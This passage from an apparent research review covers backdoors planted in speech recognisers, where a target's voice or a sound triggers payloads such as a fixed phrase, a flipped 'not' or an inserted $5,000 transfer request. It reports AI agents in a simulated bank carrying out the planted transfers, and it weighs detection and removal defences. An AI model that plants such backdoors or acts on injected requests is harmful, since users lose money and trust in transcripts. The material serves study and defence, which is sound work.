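| False activation, VoxPopuli | 0% | 0.11% |
| Word error rate, LibriSpeech | 3.46% → 4.15% | 2.4% → 3.05% |
| Word error rate, FLEURS | 6.69% → 13.24% | 9.2% → 10.29% |
| Word error rate, VoxPopuli | 12.48% → 16.21% | 13.1% → 14.67% |

Whisper's error rate nearly doubled on FLEURS. The payload never appeared there, so the extra errors must be ordinary mistakes. A buyer who compared the tampered model with the original on several kinds of speech would have reason to be suspicious. Parakeet's error rate rose by at most 1.57 percentage points, which is much easier to overlook.

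The 90.2% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points. Because no run can exceed 100%, the weakest must have reached only about 74% and the other two more than 96%. Parakeet's runs varied much less. Its lead over Whisper for this voice may come from one poor Whisper run.

Other voices made weaker triggers. Krčo and colleagues repeated the attack on Whisper-medium with four more actors, and the average success rates ranged from 49.9% for Dev Patel to 67.7% for Michael Sheen. Error rates on clean speech rose about as much as they had for Dench. It is unclear why her voice worked so much better, so her 90% success rate is a poor estimate for other voices.

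The attack also worked better on larger Whisper models. Averaged over those four actors, the success rate was 25.9% for Whisper small and 86.8% for Whisper large. A larger encoder may have more room to represent the speaker as well as the words. In the speech language models, however, the success rate fell from 32.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 18.0% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

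### Noise, echoes and telephone lines

The trigger still works after moderate changes to the audio. With noise at a tenth of the speech's power, the success rate for Dench's voice on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4%, and with moderate echoes it fell to 83.5%.

Telephone audio, which keeps only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, lowered the average success rate further, to 53.2%. The standard deviation across the three models was 49 percentage points, so one must have produced the payload almost every time, one about 60% of the time and one almost never. An attacker who has trained just one model can't assume that its backdoor will work on phone calls.

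Krčo and colleagues suspect that some of the cues the backdoor relies on lie outside the telephone band. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such cues in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*. They trained a classifier to tell 100 English speakers apart, and it identified the speaker correctly 89.3% of the time using only the frequencies from 4 to 8 kHz, which telephones remove. It reached 92.1% using only 1 to 4 kHz, most of which a telephone keeps, so a phone call still carries plenty of information about who is speaking. The weakest model probably learned to depend on cues that the call removes, while the strongest learned others.

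### Three payloads compared

The transcript "I am hacked" is useful for measuring success, but any reader would notice it. Krčo and colleagues also tried two payloads that a real attacker might prefer. The table compares all three on Whisper-medium with Dench as the target.

| Payload | Change to the transcript | Success rate | False activation | Word error rate, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
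| Fixed phrase | "I am hacked" replaces everything | 90.2% | 1.7% | 4.15% |
| Reversed negation | The model adds or removes a "not" | 35.0% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Bank transfer | A request for $5,000 follows the real words | 93.2% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The reversed negation is the hardest of the three to spot in a transcript. If the target said "do not move the forklift until noon", the model would write "do move the forklift until noon". The success rate counts only changes made in the right place and excludes clips with no suitable place. An untampered Whisper-medium scored 3.4% on this measure, so ordinary errors explain little of the attack's 35%.

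The model has to learn a rule that depends on the sentence, which is harder than learning a fixed phrase. The success rate stayed low even though Krčo and colleagues gave the altered words much more weight in training.

The tampering also did more damage to the model, raising its error rate from 6.7% to 19.7% on FLEURS and from 12.5% to 20.4% on VoxPopuli. A reader might never notice a missing "not", but someone who tested the model on clean speech would see that it had become much less accurate.

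The model learned the transfer request much better than the single "not", even though the request is far longer, because the request doesn't depend on what the target says. Replacing the whole transcript was about as easy as adding to it, at 90.2% and 93.2%. With Fortier and colleagues' single click as the trigger, replacing the transcript failed completely. A voice lasts as long as the speech does, which may be why replacement was no harder than addition here.

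### From transcript to transfer

Krčo and colleagues tested whether the added request could do harm by passing the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. They used up to 32 transcripts from each training run, all containing the request, and automatically checked whether the agent sent the money.

| Agent | Transfers, Whisper-medium transcripts | Transfers, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B transcripts |
|---|---|---|
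| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 87.5%, which matches none of these averages. GPT-4o's results with Whisper again varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of 40.7 points implies that it carried out fewer than a fifth of the requests from at least one of the three tampered models. With Qwen's transcripts, GPT-4o complied almost every time. The exact wording of the inserted request may explain the difference.

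These rates apply only to transcripts that already contained the request. Whisper-medium inserted the request in 93.2% of the target's clips, so the chance that a given utterance leads to a transfer is between about 45% (0.932 × 0.479) and about 77% (0.932 × 0.823). The attacker needs only one transfer, and at 45% per utterance, five utterances would produce at least one about 95% of the time if the attempts are independent.

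*Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the agents acted as they did because the request seemed to come straight from the user. The test was designed to give each agent the transcript as the user's main instruction, so an obedient agent should have sent the money. The experiment is therefore little help in judging how well agents detect planted instructions, since the text contained hardly any sign that the request was planted.

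A better agent wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the agent doesn't receive the audio, which is where the evidence is that the user never asked for a transfer. Asking the user to confirm each payment would help more. But if the user confirms by voice and the same tampered model transcribes the answer, the attacker's text could appear in that transcript too.

### When most speakers are not the target

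A false activation rate of 1.7% sounds low, but most systems transcribe far more speech from other people than from any one target. If p is the target's share of all utterances, s the success rate and f the false activation rate, then

target's share of activations = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a company transcribes 100,000 utterances and one in 1,000 comes from the target. With a success rate of 90.2%, the target's 100 utterances produce the payload about 90 times. With a false activation rate of 1.7%, the other 99,900 produce it about 1,698 times, so about 5% of the activations come from the target. The table keeps the success rate fixed and varies the false activation rate.

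| False activation rate | Activations by the target | Activations by others | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as for Whisper-medium on interviews | 90 | 1,698 | 5% |
| 0.11%, as for Parakeet on VoxPopuli | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 0%, as on most clean benchmarks | 90 | 0 | 100% |

At the highest of these rates, the backdoor would hardly be targeted. With the bank-transfer payload, which also had a 1.7% rate, agents like those in the test would send about 800 to 1,400 payments for the wrong people, though the bank would presumably notice long before then.

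The zero rates on the benchmarks come from audiobooks, prepared sentences and parliamentary speeches, which sound quite unlike the interviews used in the second training stage. The 1.7% comes from other people's interviews, so it is probably a better guide to meetings and conversations. But it is based on only about four false activations, and the published spread implies that one of the three models produced them all. Even a model with no false activations in 80 clips could have a true rate above 3%.

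The false activation rate also depends on who the other speakers are. Krčo and colleagues tested each backdoor on 16 people whose voices were especially close to the target's, with 20 clips each. For Dench's voice, the rate was 2.8% on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large. For Naomi Watts's voice, it was 10.9% on Whisper-medium.

Similarity didn't fully predict who would set off the backdoor, and the false activations often came from very few people. In a group with the target's accent, two speakers accounted for all 22 false activations on Whisper large, and the payload appeared in the transcripts of more than half of their 40 combined clips. In an office, a single colleague whose voice often triggers the backdoor might therefore expose the attack.

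The numbers look much better for the attacker if the tampered model runs on the target's own device. If the owner of a laptop speaks half of the utterances it hears, 98% of the activations come from the owner, even at a 1.7% false activation rate. So an attacker gains more from reaching one executive's dictation software than from reaching a call centre that serves thousands of people.

### How the encoder represents a speaker

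Researchers often find out what information a network holds by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal vectors while leaving the network unchanged. Probes recover a lot about the speaker from untampered Whisper models. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) identified a speaker's gender from Whisper large-v3's encoder with 94.6% accuracy and distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy. With Whisper base, Zhou and colleagues identified which of 20 people was speaking, with 97.5% accuracy using the third of six encoder layers and 92.0% using the last.

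The first training stage therefore didn't have to create information about the speaker. To see what that stage changed, Krčo and colleagues trained another version of Whisper-medium for just as long, using only the second stage. A probe picked out the target's voice about 98% of the time in both versions.

To measure how prominent the target's identity was in the encoder's vectors, Krčo and colleagues computed the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most from clip to clip. The target's identity explained 72% of the variation along this direction after both stages, but less than 1% without the first stage.

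*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be present in a model's vectors without being prominent. A probe predicts features from the vectors, whereas this study tried to reconstruct the vectors from known features, such as the speech sounds and the speaker. In a version of the encoder wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for transcription, the speaker's identity contributed very little to the vectors, although a probe could still recover it. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the top layers represented almost nothing else. Krčo and colleagues' first stage trained the model to transcribe and identify speakers at the same time, which probably explains how the speaker became prominent while the model could still transcribe.

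Prominence had little effect on how often the fixed phrase succeeded. In this comparison, the success rate was 83.5% with both stages and 84.9% without the first. But skipping the first stage raised the false activation rate from 0% to 2.5% and the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.15% to 5.43%. For the reversed negation, skipping it cut the success rate from 35.0% to 12.6%. A model can apparently learn a constant output from almost any cue correlated with the target's clips, but it probably needs a clearer signal of who is speaking to learn a change that depends on the sentence.

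### Swapping layers between two models

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Krčo and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They chose 16 real clips of Dench for which the two-stage model wrote the payload and the one-stage model did not. They ran both models on each clip and copied the output of one late encoder layer from the two-stage model into the one-stage model. The one-stage model then finished the transcription with its own remaining layers and decoder.

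It wrote the payload for 12 of the 16 clips. Its decoder must therefore already have been able to produce the payload, but lacked the right signal from the encoder for those clips. Copying in the other direction, at any layer from the seventh onwards, removed the payload from the two-stage model's output.

This is good evidence that the backdoor's signal passes through the late encoder layers, but weaker evidence that the signal is the speaker's identity. A layer's output contains everything the encoder has computed about the clip, and the test copied all of it. Copying only the direction that represents identity would distinguish the effect of identity from that of the other information. The test also used clips on which the models were known to disagree, so 12 out of 16 isn't an estimate of how often a swap would work on her speech in general.

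In the two-stage Whisper-medium model, the signal that separates the target from other speakers appears in the last third of the encoder. It may appear elsewhere in Parakeet, which Krčo and colleagues didn't test this way. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) compared where probes work best in 24 untampered speech models. Accent was easiest to recover 62% of the way through the encoder in Whisper-medium, but 34% of the way through in a close relative of the tampered Parakeet. If speaker identity follows the same pattern as accent, a defender who inspected only the late layers of a Parakeet model might look in the wrong place.

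### Why the attack works on a CTC model

Parakeet's 97.0% does not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that CTC resisted the crafted sounds they tested. Those sounds lasted four seconds and had to work on fixed weights, whereas here fine-tuning adapts the weights and the trigger lasts as long as the speech.

To write "I am hacked", the model has to output the pieces of the phrase once, in the right order, and blanks everywhere else. If the output at each frame depended only on the voice, every frame would favour the same label, so the encoder must also use context from the whole recording to determine which frames produce the phrase. Parakeet's success rate shows that fine-tuning can teach this, at least for a short phrase.

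The CTC model was also not clearly harder to attack than Whisper with the four other actors' voices. The average success rate was 61.9% for Parakeet and 59.8% for Whisper-medium.

Krčo and colleagues didn't test the reversed negation or the bank transfer on Parakeet. The transfer request might not fit in a short recording, because three seconds of speech gives the model only about 37 frames, and so at most 37 labels, for both the target's words and the attacker's request. Reversing a negation needs hardly any extra space, but the model would have to learn when to leave out a clearly spoken "not", and even Whisper usually failed at that.

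## Blocking, detecting and removing backdoors

An attacker who publishes a tampered model has done most of the work before anyone downloads it, so the owner's first chance to stop a backdoor is when choosing which file to download. The owner can also defend against backdoors later, through the training data, any further training, the audio that reaches the model and the software that acts on the transcript.

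### Checking where the weights came from

A publisher can post a hash of a model's weights, as some dataset makers now do for their images, so that users can tell whether a file has changed. The check is quick, but users have to get the hash from a place the attacker doesn't control, because someone who uploads a tampered copy of Whisper can post a matching hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

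A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. It wouldn't expose an insider who tampers with the model before the company signs it, one of the attackers Krčo and colleagues consider. It also doesn't cover models derived from the signed one, since fine-tuning changes the weights and converting the file for another program can change them too. Someone who wants a medical version of Whisper has to trust whoever made it or fine-tune OpenAI's own file themselves. Scanning the download for malicious software doesn't help much either, because a backdoored model can consist entirely of ordinary numbers.

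Testing an unfamiliar model on clean speech catches only careless tampering. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored HuBERT encoder for transcription, its word error rate on clean speech was 11.4%, the same as the untampered version's. A tester could also play the model a collection of likely triggers, and a siren would have revealed this backdoor. But Yun and colleagues built another version that reacts to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the error rate to 81.9%, while either sound alone or the two in reverse order left it below 15%. With 100 candidate sounds, a tester would have to try 9,900 ordered pairs. A trigger can also be a particular person's voice, and a tester can't try every voice.

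### Sorting the training examples into clusters

A model owner who fine-tunes on other people's recordings can check them for poisoned examples before training the final model. One well-known method, activation clustering, assumes that clean and poisoned examples given the same label produce different activations inside the network.

Suppose a training set for a single-word classifier has 1,000 clips labelled "stop", and 50 of them are really other words with a car horn added. The network learns to recognise the real clips by the sound of the word and the false ones by the horn, so its internal vectors for the two groups should differ. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the vectors for all the "stop" clips and uses an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. If one cluster contains the poisoned clips, the defender deletes them and trains again. The method requires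 access to the training data and an extra round of training.

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier and colleagues tried this on their speech language model. Transcription has no group of examples with the same label, so they mixed 10,000 clean recordings with 500 poisoned ones. They reduced each of the encoder's vectors to 20 numbers and grouped them into two clusters. The method failed for transcription, emotion, age and gender. Neither cluster isolated the poisoned recordings, and the clusters separated men from women except when gender was the task under attack.

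The arithmetic of clustering makes this unsurprising. The algorithm, k-means, chooses the cluster centres that minimise the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. Splitting off a group lowers that average by

reduction = p × (1 − p) × d²

where p is the group's share of the examples and d is the distance between its centre and the centre of the rest. If half the speakers are women, splitting by gender gives 0.25 × d². The poison made up only 4.8% of the examples, which gives 0.045 × d². The poisoned vectors would have to be about 2.3 times as far from the clean ones as women's are from men's before two clusters would separate them. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they would have to be about 16 times as far.

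With four clusters, the poisoned recordings formed their own cluster for every task. But Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, knowing which recordings they had poisoned. A real defender would not know how many clusters to ask for or which one to delete. In the emotion data, one of the four clusters consisted mostly of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", which a defender could easily have mistaken for the poison. Web audio varies in language, microphone and background noise, so it would presumably form many more harmless clusters.

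For a small fine-tuning set, listening to every clip may take less work. Bartolini and colleagues describe a robotics scenario with 1,700 training clips. If those clips average five seconds, one person could hear them all in under two and a half hours, and would easily notice a label that ends in "shut down" when nobody says those words.

### Comparing labels with a second recogniser

The owner can also check labels automatically by running another recogniser over the training audio and comparing its transcripts with the labels. Ngo and colleagues filtered web captions this way and discarded 54.8% of their hours of audio, which is practical only for someone with plenty of data. They measured the gain in ordinary accuracy but did not plant false captions, so they did not test whether the filter catches poisoned data.

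Their filter rejects captions that differ a lot from the machine transcript, so it would miss small additions. The owner of a fine-tuning set can instead check which words differ. Suppose 85 labels contain the words "shut down", but none of the second recogniser's transcripts of those clips do. Its ordinary mistakes should be scattered over many different words, so the same two extra words in 85 labels would stand out, even though each label is only slightly wrong.

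This works only if the payload is a fixed phrase and the second recogniser doesn't have the same backdoor. A recogniser from an unrelated family is safer than another model derived from Whisper.

It would also miss most of the poisoned recordings in VenoMave, Aghakhani and colleagues' attack on a digit recogniser, because most of them still sound like their labels.

### Removing a backdoor with clean fine-tuning

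The owner of a suspect model can fine-tune it on correctly labelled speech. Krčo and colleagues tried this on models that had learned to write "I am hacked" when Dev Patel or Naomi Watts spoke. They used three clean datasets: speeches from the European Parliament, celebrity interviews without the target, and interviews that included the target. The table gives the success rates.

| Model and target | Before | Parliament | Interviews without target | Interviews with target |
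|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Any of the three datasets was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper, so the model's owner doesn't need to know whose voice triggers it. Qwen's backdoors were much harder to remove. The parliamentary speeches lowered their average success rate only from about 46% to 32%, and with the interviews that excluded Watts, the backdoor triggered by her voice still worked almost a third of the time.

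These two voices were among the weaker triggers. Krčo and colleagues did not repeat the test with Judi Dench's voice, a much stronger one. They also give no word error rates for the repaired models, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

Correctly labelled speech from the target removed the backdoor in all four cases, presumably because it contradicts the backdoor directly. A model's owner can't collect recordings of every possible target, but a company worried about an attack on one executive could include that person's speech in its fine-tuning data.

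Yun and colleagues' backdoor survived much more fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the tampered HuBERT encoder for transcription on 10 hours of labelled speech, a normal amount for such a model. With a siren in the background, the fine-tuned model still got 98.4% of words wrong, compared with 14.4% for an untampered model. The error rate fell below 20% only when they used at least 80 hours of speech and about 12.8 times as much training time. A company could do that, but someone following a guide that uses five hours of audio probably wouldn't.

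Pruning, which removes the neurons that seem to matter more for the trigger than for ordinary speech, was a worse trade-off. Removing 60% of them cut the error rate with the siren to 37.3% but doubled the rate on clean speech to 23.4%.

The siren and the voices may differ because clean speech from many people, all with correct transcripts, trains a recogniser to ignore who is talking. This works against a voice trigger even when the target is absent from the data. Clean speech without sirens doesn't train the model to ignore sirens. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since Qwen kept its voice backdoor through the same kind of training.

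### Building on a poisoned part

Developers often take one part from another developer's model and train the rest themselves. Fortier and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this. They took one part at a time from their fully poisoned system, froze its weights and trained the other two parts on clean data.

| Poisoned part that they reused | Success rate, transcription | Success rate, emotion |
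|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0% | 17.2% |

Only the poisoned encoder clearly carried the emotion backdoor into the new system, and nothing carried the transcription backdoor. To find where the transcription backdoor disappeared, Fortier and colleagues compared vectors for the same recordings with and without the typewriter clicks. The clicks changed the encoder's output sharply, but after the newly trained connector the two sets of vectors were almost identical. For emotion, they remained slightly apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.93.

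Fortier and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to erase when the planted answer strongly conflicts with the correct one. A recording of "do not move the forklift until noon" has only one correct transcript, and "This is a malicious sentence" is clearly wrong. Emotion is harder to judge, and even the clean system identified it correctly only 61.2% of the time. A frightened voice could plausibly be labelled angry, so clean training would do less to undo the planted answer. The backdoors for gender and age also disappeared, which fits this explanation well for gender but less well for age, a vaguer judgement.

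Another possible explanation is that the new connector, whose clean training data contains no clicks, learns to pass on only what the language model needs for ordinary speech. The encoder's signal for "This is a malicious sentence" probably has no use in ordinary speech, so nothing in training would lead the connector to preserve it. The emotion backdoor may instead make a click look like real anger, which the connector has to pass on for the system to recognise angry people.

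If this is right, the main risk is an encoder that represents its trigger as ordinary speech. If an encoder gave a car horn the same vectors as a spoken "shut down", any decoder trained on top of it could transcribe the horn as "shut down", even if the decoder's training data were clean.

Both explanations suggest that an added phrase might be harder to erase than a replaced transcript. A horn that sounds during a pause doesn't conflict with any spoken word, and a decoder has to be able to write "shut down". The reassuring 0% result comes from a replacement attack on a system with a WavLM encoder, so it is weak evidence about a phrase added to Whisper's output.

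A simple precaution would be to mix horns, alarms, keyboard clicks and similar sounds into the clean training data without changing the transcripts. This would train the model against many likely triggers. The nearest evidence is that Bartolini and colleagues' hydraulic-lift sound, used as a trigger, worked poorly in clips without speech, perhaps because the training set contained similar noise with blank transcripts.

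All these backdoors were added after the model's main training. It is unclear whether clean fine-tuning would remove one that a model learned from web data during pretraining. Such a backdoor might be easy to remove because it would rest on very few examples, or unusually hard to remove because it would have formed and survived among millions of clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened one backdoor in a text model only slowly, but they planted it partway through pretraining. Nobody knows whether the result carries over to speech.

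### Cutting out everything that isn't speech

A trigger can't work if it never reaches the model. Bartolini and colleagues tried to filter triggers out with Silero VAD, a small speech detector. Their software turns the volume down, splits the recording into chunks and uses the detector to estimate how likely each chunk is to contain speech. The shorter of the two chunk lengths they tried was 512 audio samples, or 32 milliseconds. The software discards chunks that score below a threshold, joins the rest, restores the volume and passes the result to Whisper. Turning the volume down lowers the scores of other sounds while barely affecting those of speech.

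The filter was tested on five backdoored copies of Whisper tiny, one for each trigger sound. It almost eliminated the backdoors set off by a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. The car horn was the hardest trigger to block. When it came after the speech, the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%, averaged over several filter settings.

Silero's score for each chunk depends partly on the chunks before it. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that a long sentence keeps the score high enough for the horn to get through. Background chatter caused a similar problem, probably because the detector could not separate the trigger from the voices.

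The filter also removes some real speech. Without it, the models had a word error rate of about 1%. The most aggressive filtering raised that to as much as 9.5%, and the compromise that Bartolini and colleagues recommend raised it to 4%. For seven-word commands, a 4% rate means about one wrong word in every four commands, instead of one in every fourteen without the filter. The extra computing matters less, since the filter and Whisper tiny together still processed recordings in much less time than they lasted.

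A speech detector can't remove a trigger that overlaps the words, such as the repeated clicks in Fortier and colleagues' attack, without removing the words too. Bartolini and colleagues cite an attack on speaker recognition that uses short silences added to a recording as its trigger. Two speech detectors failed to stop it, but Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the attack's creators tested the detectors with default settings and that tuning might have helped.

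Deleting frames without checking what they contain is worse than doing nothing. When Yun and colleagues removed 30% of the input frames, the error rate on clean speech rose from 11.4% to 39.7%, and the siren still ruined 99.1% of the words.

### Disguising the speaker

A speech detector doesn't help against a voice trigger, because the trigger is the speech itself. Krčo and colleagues therefore tried voice anonymisation, which changes a recording so that listeners or software can't tell who is speaking.

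One anonymisation method, McAdams, shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. It reduced the success rates for Patel and Watts to between 3.4% and 12.9% on Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The other method, ASR-BN, extracts the spoken content and generates a new recording of it in a different voice. It reduced the reported rates to 0.6% or less. However, an attacker who prepares for anonymisation can largely restore the backdoor.

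Krčo and colleagues don't report how much either method reduces accuracy. ASR-BN also depends on a separate speech recogniser. If the owner trusts that recogniser, using its transcript may be simpler.

### Detectors built for single words

Some defences try to detect triggers in incoming audio. In 2019, Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP, which several later methods build on. It mixes the incoming recording with many others and measures the model's confidence in its answers. Mixing two people's commands normally lowers a classifier's confidence, but if a trigger controls the answer, confidence stays high whatever else is in the mixture.

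STRIP measures this uncertainty with entropy, averaged over N mixtures:

average entropy = (1/N) × Σ [−Σ p(word) × log₂ p(word)]

The outer sum runs over the mixtures, and the inner sum over the words the classifier can choose. If the classifier gives four words a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one of ten words a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is only about 0.1 bits. An unusually low average entropy across the mixtures suggests a trigger.

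Xin and Lv (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, adapted the method to audio by fixing the loudness of the added recordings relative to the original. The defender needs some clean recordings to set the detection threshold, and needs access to the model's probabilities. In their tests, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean clips missed between 0% and 10% of triggered ones.

SpeechGuard then tries to clean the flagged clips instead of rejecting them. A second network either keeps each small region of the spectrogram or blanks it out as part of the trigger. This cut the attacks' success rates from at least 97.9% to below 10%, about what random guessing among ten words would give. The classifiers then recognised the real word in 61% to 95% of the cleaned clips.

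The results were worst when the trigger was random noise, because noise covers the same frequencies as speech. When the cleaning network was trained on noise, accuracy on clean clips fell by 14 to 36 percentage points, so wrongly flagging a clean clip can cause recognition errors. The network also has to learn from pairs of poisoned and clean clips, and a defender would struggle to find clean versions of an attacker's recordings.

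In *STEP*, Wang and colleagues add a test for triggers that don't survive mixing. They distort the recording in ways that shouldn't change the model's answer, such as adding echoes, filtering out high frequencies or changing the speed. If the answer changes, the original answer may have depended on a trigger that the distortion disrupted. The method needs only the model's final answer, but it runs the model 26 times for each recording.

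Wang and colleagues compared STEP and STRIP on seven attacks against a model that identifies speakers. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector misses the same share of triggered recordings as it wrongly flags among clean ones. It averaged 4.5% for STEP and 13.5% for STRIP. The gap was widest for a trigger made by changing the emotion in a voice, with 6.8% for STEP and 29.7% for STRIP. A 4.5% error rate means about 450 false alarms for every 10,000 clean recordings.

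These studies report no results on full transcription for either SpeechGuard or STEP. Xin and Lv describe SpeechGuard as a defence for speech recognition, but they tested it on two small networks that choose among ten commands or ten digits. Wang and colleagues tested STEP on command classification and speaker recognition, and leave transcription to future work.

The detector is hard to adapt to transcription because a clean recogniser's transcript nearly always changes when two sentences are mixed together. Checking only whether the transcript changed is therefore no longer useful. The detector would need to measure how similar two transcripts are, or look for words that persist. If "shut down" appears in the transcript of every mixture while the other words change, that would be suspicious. Running the model 26 times would also slow processing. At the speed measured for Whisper large-v3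 on the Open ASR Leaderboard, an hour of computing would cover about 6 hours of audio instead of 146.

A voice trigger might get past the distortion test too. In Krčo and colleagues' experiments, noise and moderate echoes only modestly weakened the backdoor triggered by Dench's voice, so the model's output would usually stay the same.

### Two recognisers at once

For full transcripts, running a second recogniser alongside the first and comparing their transcripts looks more promising. If the second has no matching backdoor, it should transcribe what the person said without the payload. The comparison doesn't depend on what the trigger is, so it could work for horns, clicks and voices.

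Recognisers without backdoors also disagree, so the owner has to allow for ordinary differences between transcripts. Krčo and colleagues scored one Whisper model's transcripts of interviews against another's, with no backdoor involved, and found a word error rate of about 11%. A single missing "not" would be hard to notice among that many differences.

The kind of disagreement between two recognisers is more useful than the amount. In the test of the backdoor that reverses negations, the untampered Whisper-medium disagreed with Whisper-large about a negation on only 3.4% of the target speaker's suitable clips, and on none of the other speakers'. A system that raises an alarm only for this kind of disagreement might therefore produce few false alarms. Disagreements about names, amounts and commands would also need checking, and the false alarm rate for those could be higher.

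Running NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B alongside Whisper large-v3 would take only about 5% longer than running Whisper alone, because Parakeet is so much faster. Parakeet also comes from a different model family, which makes a shared weakness less likely. However, if both models were trained on the same poisoned recordings, they might both output the payload.

### Limiting what a transcript can set off

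An owner can also limit the harm from a payload that gets through. In Krčo and colleagues' simulated bank, a single transcript led an agent to send $5,000. The owner could let the agent prepare a payment but have the bank's software hold it until the user sees the recipient and amount on a screen and taps to approve. This protects against universal perturbations and ordinary mistakes as well as backdoors, and the owner doesn't need to know the trigger.

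The limit has to be in software that the transcript can't influence. Telling the agent to be careful with payments is weaker protection, because what looks like a direct request from its user may override that instruction.

Approval steps make a voice assistant less convenient, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. These steps are better suited to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. For smaller actions, the owner can set fixed limits, such as a daily spending cap or a list of approved recipients. An attacker could still cause harm, but only within those limits.

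Bartolini and colleagues' payloads included "turn left" and "Hey RV, stop". A robot can check its sensors before it turns, but it has to stop as soon as anyone tells it to, without waiting for approval. An attacker with a working trigger could therefore keep halting the robot, and the owner would have to accept these interruptions to keep a reliable emergency stop.

These limits don't help when the transcript is the product, as with medical notes or court records. Keeping the recording lets someone check a disputed sentence later, though it takes up storage and reduces privacy. If a hospital deletes the audio as soon as the note is finished, it may be deleting the only evidence of what the patient said.
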